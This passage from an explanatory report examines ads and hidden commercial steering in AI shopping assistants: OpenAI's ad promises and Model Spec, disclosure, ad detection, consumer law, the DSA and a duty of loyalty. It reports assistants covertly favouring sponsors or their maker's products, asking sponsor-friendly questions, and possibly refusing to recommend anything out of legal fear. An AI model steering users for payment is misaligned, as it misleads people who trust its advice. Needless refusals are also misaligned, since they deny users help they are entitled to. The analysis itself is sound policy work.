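OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, which would rule out instructions like those in the flight test. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. These figures suggest that users tolerate the ads, but are poor evidence that the answers are independent, because users have no reason to lose trust over an influence they don't notice.

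Outsiders can check that the ads are labeled and appear outside the answer. Comparing free accounts with ads on and off would only partly test the promise, because both accounts may well use the same model, in which case any influence from training would affect both. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model trained to bring in advertising revenue. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. To rule it out, an auditor would need to know what OpenAI rewards its models for, and OpenAI's announcement of the ads doesn't offer anyone access to that information.

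OpenAI lists independent answers among the things that "will always remain true", and a false marketing claim can break consumer law. dfewer therefore goes too far in *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post on the website of CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. The post calls the promise "a marketing pitch, not an obligation" and objects that OpenAI hasn't committed itself to keeping it. But OpenAI could still withdraw the promise, just as it relaxed its ban on health ads within months.

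dfewer also proposes a remedy, which is to require companies to separate the system that writes answers from the one that sells ads, and to have independent auditors check the separation. An auditor could do this by tracing what data each system receives. That would be much easier than judging whether thousands of answers are neutral. It would catch a list of sponsors passed to the answering model, but not a manager who chose between two versions of the model by comparing their ad revenue.

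### The Model Spec

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values that include honesty and human agency. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version adds principles on helping users understand things and decide for themselves. An assistant that followed them would explain to the parent how two laptops differ instead of pushing one.

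The previous version, from OpenAI (2025), has more specific rules about selling. Root rules, which nobody can override, have the most authority, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, the instructions of the developer (usually what this report calls the operator) and the user's requests. One root rule forbids a model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI. In the example given, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and ChatGPT should explain that the free one may be enough.

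An operator has much more freedom. In another example, a shop called Acme tells the model not to bring up other shops and to steer customers towards Acme's products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the model should decline and offer to describe Acme's similar ones. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out in an open market. This argument is weak when the steering is hidden, since customers who don't know they are being steered have no reason to leave. The Acme example is also an easy case, because customers know whose shop they are in. A travel site that seems to compare all airlines on equal terms is more likely to mislead customers.

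In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, so an operator's instruction still outranks a user's request. However, OpenAI has moved the rule on controlling side effects, which include spending money, from the root level in the 2025 version down to the user level, and this could affect agents that buy things. Mowshowitz reports an assessment by Claude Opus that little has changed in practice, given what users could already authorise. But the 2025 version allowed developers as well as users to override user-level rules. If that is still so, a shop that earns more from larger orders could now tell its agent to be less careful about unexpected spending.

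Outsiders can read the Model Spec and test models against it through the API, for instance by asking about paid plans a few hundred times. However, the Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Dubash and Friedler found a slight preference for OpenAI's own products in its models, which may be one such shortfall, though it may have come from training data rather than any pursuit of revenue.

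### Google, Amazon and assistants without ads

Google's rules have long barred companies from paying for a higher position in its unpaid search results. Outsiders can check whether the ads in and around its AI Overviews are labeled, and they can look up advertisers in Google's public Ads Transparency Center. The database shows which ads a company has run, but not what an overview would have recommended without them. A researcher who found that advertisers appeared often in the overviews would still have to rule out that they appeared because they were the best-known companies.

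Amazon's Rufus also carried ads before it became Alexa for Shopping, as Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* notes. In 2024 Amazon told advertisers that Rufus might use a shopper's conversation to write text to accompany an ad. A label would identify the sponsor, but the shopper would also be reading a sales pitch written for them. An outsider could count how often the assistant recommends Amazon's own brands over products with similar prices and ratings, but only Amazon can see whether its profit on each product affects the ranking.

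Refusing all ads is the easiest policy for outsiders to check, because a single ad would violate it. The company also has no advertisers to please when deciding how to train its models. Schneier on Security argues that ad-funded assistants will, like search engines, come to serve the company's needs more than the user's. The essay suggests that public agencies build models under public oversight, and that private companies make commitments and keep them consistently and verifiably.

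An assistant without ads can still favour its maker's products, as Anthropic's models did in Parikh's test, or be swayed by listings that sellers have rewritten for that purpose. A travel site can also build an assistant on a model from a company that doesn't run ads, then add its own sponsors to the system prompt.

### What a label can show

A label works best when the paid content is a separate item, such as an ad below the answer. If payment affects the rest of the answer, the label has to convey much more:

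| What the seller pays for | What a disclosure could tell the user | What the user still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| An ad below the answer | Who paid for it | Why this advertiser won the space |
| A higher place in the ranking | Which laptops moved up | Which laptop dropped off the list |
| Favourable wording | Who paid for the description | How the assistant would otherwise have described the laptops |
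| A question that suits the sponsor | Who benefits from the question | What the assistant should have asked |

In the book experiment, a label and a warning had at most a moderate effect. A more useful disclosure would show what the payment changed. If an operator boosts a sponsored laptop from 24th place to third, it could tell the parent that the laptop would otherwise have been 24th. The operator can easily calculate this by running the ranking again without the boost. To show how the sponsor affected the wording, the operator could offer a button that displays the answer written without the sponsor's instructions. This would require an extra model call, and many people would never press the button, but journalists and auditors could.

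Selective questions are harder to deal with, because even a shopper who knew that a question had a sponsor would have to work out what the assistant hadn't asked. The assistant would probably help more by saying what it hadn't asked before recommending anything. In Li's headphone example, it could say that it had asked about comfort and battery life but not about sound quality, and that the answer might change its recommendation.

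### Finding ads automatically

If an operator doesn't label its ads, software might be able to find them. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024). They collected search queries and generated answers, and had a language model work ads into some of the answers. General language models struggled to detect the ads, but smaller models trained specifically to recognise them had precision and recall above 0.9.

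A detector this good would be less reliable if hidden ads were rare. Suppose it catches 90% of answers with ads and wrongly flags 10% of answers without them. If 20 answers in 1,000 contain an ad, it catches 18 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. That could still be good enough for an auditor who checks each flagged answer by hand, but shoppers would soon ignore a browser extension that warned them so often.

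Software can also recognise promotional language more easily than it can tell whether someone paid for it. A model may praise Apple because of its training, in the same enthusiastic words a sponsor might have paid for. Operators could respond to detection by making their ads sound more neutral, which still worked for the concealed version of the book chatbot. If an assistant influences users through a question or an omission, the text may contain no ad to detect.

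Detectors therefore seem most useful for finding suspicious answers among the thousands collected in an audit. For questions, a checker could instead look for a missing trade-off, as the model that reviewed Li's conversations did. It would also need to avoid flagging good conversations.

### American law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

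The law applies to company promises as well as ads. If OpenAI falsely tells users that ads don't influence answers, that statement could itself be deceptive. The FTC would have to prove that the statement was false, but unlike an outside researcher, it can demand system prompts, contracts and internal emails.

In 2020 the FTC alleged that LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, had told consumers its rankings were objective while selling places in them to the highest bidder. LendEDU settled for $350,000. A travel assistant that claimed to be impartial but recommended airlines according to how much they paid it would look very similar. If the assistant made no such claim, the FTC would have to argue that customers expect impartiality anyway.

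In 2013, FTC staff also wrote to search engine companies that paid results should be easy to tell apart from unpaid ones, with clear labels and visual cues. If results come through a voice interface, the company should disclose the payment aloud. In a 2023 post on generative AI, they extended the principle to AI output and wrote that people should know when a commercial relationship is behind a recommendation. A small "Sponsored" link that half of users miss, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, wouldn't meet this guidance. The guidance isn't binding, but it indicates how the FTC might apply Section 5.

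The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed one of the agency's main ways of getting money back for consumers. A company could therefore profit from hidden payments for several years and then face little more than an order to stop.

### Consumer law in the EU and Britain

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more specific. Since 2022, it has required companies to clearly disclose ads and payments for higher ranking in search results. Failing to do so is always illegal, so an authority doesn't have to show that it changed anyone's decision. The rule also covers indirect payment, such as a higher commission in return for a better place. If a travel site like the one in the flight test moved some airlines up in exchange for a 10% commission, it would probably have to tell customers.

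The Directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology produces it. A list of laptops from an assistant seems to fit this definition. A site that lets people search for products from several sellers must also explain the main factors that determine the order, and their relative importance. An accurate explanation is hard to give for a language model, since its maker may not know why it ranks one brand above another.

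The rule applies less clearly to sponsored wording and questions. An authority could rely on the Directive's general ban on misleading omissions, which covers hidden commercial intent. It would then have to show that the practice was likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Experiments like the one with books could supply this evidence if they tested the operator's actual assistant. In 2025 the European Commission consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law on manipulative design and personalisation.

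Britain has similar general rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to enforce them without going to court first, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These powers are a much stronger deterrent than the FTC's. The British advertising industry's own code also requires ads to be recognisable as ads.

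The CMA can also impose conduct rules on Google's general search business, under a special status it gave the business in October 2025. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed a rule that would require Google to show that it ranks results fairly. The rule could make suspicious recommendations easier to investigate, because Google would have to supply an explanation that outsiders can now only guess at.

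### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the act, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists the Commission's press release as IP/26/1772 and notes that the companies supplied the user numbers themselves. OpenAI has four months to comply, so the extra duties begin around the start of January 2027.

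OpenAI will have to assess and mitigate systemic risks and pay for independent audits. Shopping advice falls within the risk assessment because the DSA's list of risks includes harm to consumer protection. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the assessment must also cover the advertising system. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its ads.

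The repository will list who paid for each ad, when it ran and how the advertiser targeted it. Researchers could use it to check whether ads for payday loans, for example, went to particular groups. They currently have to create dozens of accounts and hold thousands of conversations to collect ads. The repository won't include ChatGPT's answers, so it won't show whether an advertiser's laptop also did better in ChatGPT's own recommendations.

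Internal data could help answer that question, and approved researchers can request it to study systemic risks and to judge whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. The organisation AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites by taking their clicks. A team studying recommendations could ask OpenAI for a sample of shopping questions, the candidates that ChatGPT retrieved for each, and a list of the companies that were advertising at the time. The team could then test whether a product's chances of being recommended change when its maker starts or stops buying ads.

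Researchers without this approval have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This may be less useful than it is on a social network, because ChatGPT normally shows an answer only to the person who asked, so researchers would still have to generate most of the answers themselves.

It's also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The figure of 159.1 million counts users of its search function, and ChatGPT often answers without searching. If the parent asks for a light laptop and ChatGPT replies from what it learned in training, OpenAI might argue that this wasn't a search. The company told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*). The risk assessment must include related systems, and the Commission can investigate them. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count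 as one. Limiting the designation to search would make little sense for shopping, since the model's training affects which products it searches for.

The Commission designated the first group of services in April 2023, and their first audit reports became public in November 2024, about 19 months later. At the same pace, ChatGPT's first report would appear in spring 2028. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but the DSA mainly targets problems that affect society as a whole, so a parent who bought the wrong laptop would have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

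The designation already brings ChatGPT under some of the same rules as its competitors. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* counts 28 designated services, including Google Search and Amazon's shop. More rules could follow under the Digital Markets Act, which bans the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. The act already applies to Amazon's marketplace and Google Search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it realistic that the Commission will extend the act to ChatGPT if OpenAI meets the thresholds.

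### A duty of loyalty

These laws all deal with particular practices, and operators can invent new practices. A duty of loyalty would instead require a company to put the interests of the people who rely on it ahead of its own. Lawyers and American investment advisers owe such a duty to their clients. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, argues that technology companies should owe it too, and so shouldn't be allowed to use people's data or design products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Senator Brian Schatz proposed a duty of loyalty for online services in the Data Care Act in 2018, but neither that bill nor the versions introduced over the next five years became law.

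The argument applies well to AI assistants because users explain their needs, budget and worries to them much as they would to a professional, and often can't judge the advice. The duty would cover a slanted question as well as a hidden ad. An authority would only have to decide whether the operator had designed the assistant to work against its users, not whether an omission counts as a search result.

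Critics object that the duty is too vague. The parent benefits from spending less, but also from getting a laptop that lasts, and reasonable advisers would disagree about which matters more. A company afraid of being sued might have its assistant refuse to recommend anything or overrule what users say they want. OpenAI warns against overruling users in a passage of its new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, arguing that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. A narrower duty would avoid most of this problem. It could forbid an operator to take payment for changing a recommendation, without requiring every recommendation to be the best possible one.

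Lina Khan and David Pozen raise a different objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors already have duties to shareholders, who want more advertising revenue, so a company that depends on ads would have divided loyalties if it also owed a duty to users. A statute could settle the legal conflict, because directors' duties don't require them to break the law. The commercial pressure would remain, so the duty to users would need audits and penalties to enforce it.

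Customers don't expect an assistant in Acme's shop to send them to a cheaper rival, and a law requiring this might lead Acme to close the assistant. The legal duty would probably have to depend on what users can reasonably expect. A shop's assistant could promote the shop's goods but could not hide that a product is unsuitable, while a general assistant or comparison site would have to treat sellers alike.

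The most common objection is that free access depends on ads. eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* quotes OpenAI's position that it needs to reach "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions". Those people may gain more from an assistant with ads than from no assistant. dfewer replies that the choice is unfair because free users must accept fewer messages to avoid ads, and people on the cheap Go plan can't turn them off.

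Whether free access could continue without ads depends on how much they earn. At the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's ads brought in at most about a dollar per user a year, so OpenAI could probably have replaced the income without ending free access. If it reaches its goal of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030 and has two billion users, ads will bring in $50 per user a year, which many people couldn't or wouldn't pay. But the narrower version of a duty of loyalty would allow labelled ads below an independent answer, so it would cost only the extra money that ads inside the answer could earn.

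Financial advice offers some evidence of how a stricter rule might work. At the end of 2012, Britain banned commissions to advisers on most retail investments. In 2016, a review by the government and the financial regulator judged that the higher standards were valuable, but that advice was expensive and often not worth the cost for people with small sums to invest. An AI answer costs far less than an hour with an adviser, so a stricter rule for assistants would probably reduce access less.

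A company that accepted the duty would still have to work out how to build a loyal assistant. In the flight test, an instruction to act only in the customer's interests reduced the bias in many models but increased it in GPT-5.1. A law would therefore have to judge companies by how their assistants behave rather than by their system prompts.

### When sellers respond with their prices

All the protections so far aim to make recommendations fair. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses an economic model to show that even a perfectly honest assistant can leave some shoppers worse off. The model has three products, A (high quality), B (medium) and C (low). A platform hosts two of them and earns commission on their sales. An outside company sells the third, which shoppers on the platform don't normally see.

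Shoppers differ in how much they will pay for quality. If θ is the value a shopper places on a unit of quality, the benefit from product *i*, with quality *q_i* and price *p_i*, can be written as

U_i = θq_i − p_i

When people compare two products, they give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. An AI assistant knows each shopper's preferences (θ), has access to all three products and recommends the two with the highest true benefit. The shopper then chooses between those two, still giving too much weight to the attribute that stands out. Amazon has started to give its customers this kind of wider access through its Shop Direct programme, which includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants.

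Suppose the platform hosts laptops A and C. These numbers are an illustration rather than results from the paper:

| Laptop | Value to the parent (θq) | Price without AI | Price with the assistant | Benefit without AI | Benefit with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,200 | €900 | €880 | €300 | €320 |
| B | €1,000 | not shown | €720 | not shown | €280 |
| C | €500 | €450 | €430 | €50 | €70 |

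Without AI, the parent compares A and C. A costs twice as much but is worth 2.4 times as much, so quality stands out and the parent buys A, for a benefit of €300. With AI, the assistant correctly recommends A and B. A now costs 22% more than B but is worth only 20% more, so price stands out. If the parent then counts quality at 70% of its true value, A's quality advantage of €200 feels like €140, which is less than the €160 saved by choosing B. The parent buys B for a benefit of €280, which is €20 less than without AI, even though the assistant recommended A and A had become cheaper.

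Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. It affects only some shoppers, and consumers as a group can still gain. Sponsorship doesn't cause it, so no label or ban on payments would prevent it. The assistant might prevent it by considering how people compare prices when it chooses the second laptop for the shortlist. But hiding B for the parent's own good would look a lot like steering.

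Prices can also rise. The model assumes that laptops cost nothing to make and that B's maker has to charge everyone the same price, but the assistant shows B beside A to some shoppers and beside C to others. Suppose 100 shoppers would pay €700 for B and another 60 would pay only €400. At €700, the maker earns €70,000. At €400, it sells 160 laptops but earns only €64,000, so it keeps the price high and loses the 60 sales. With less price competition from B, A's maker can charge more too. When the platform hosts A and B, the assistant can raise both prices above what they would be on a platform without AI.

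Letting an agent choose for the shopper removes the misjudgement, because the agent picks the product with the highest true benefit, but it doesn't guarantee lower prices. Shoppers who underestimate differences in quality are less willing to pay for a better product, which holds its price down. An agent accounts for those differences fully, so the maker of a better product can charge more. In some versions of the model, the platform's preferred AI design leaves both the platform and consumers worse off than they would be without AI.

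Better knowledge of the user can have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kumar and colleagues in which a platform that earns commission may want its assistant to ask more questions, because this leads to higher prices. The price rise can cancel out what shoppers gain from a better match. If the assistant's questions lead the parent to a laptop worth €80 more to them, but laptops then cost €90 more, the parent is €10 worse off.

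These results are theoretical and depend on assumptions, such as an assistant that knows exactly what each shopper wants, so they don't show how often prices rise in practice. To find out, researchers would have to track sellers' prices and shoppers' purchases before and after an assistant is introduced. A trial that gives the assistant to a small share of customers can't measure this, because sellers have little reason to change their prices until many shoppers use it.
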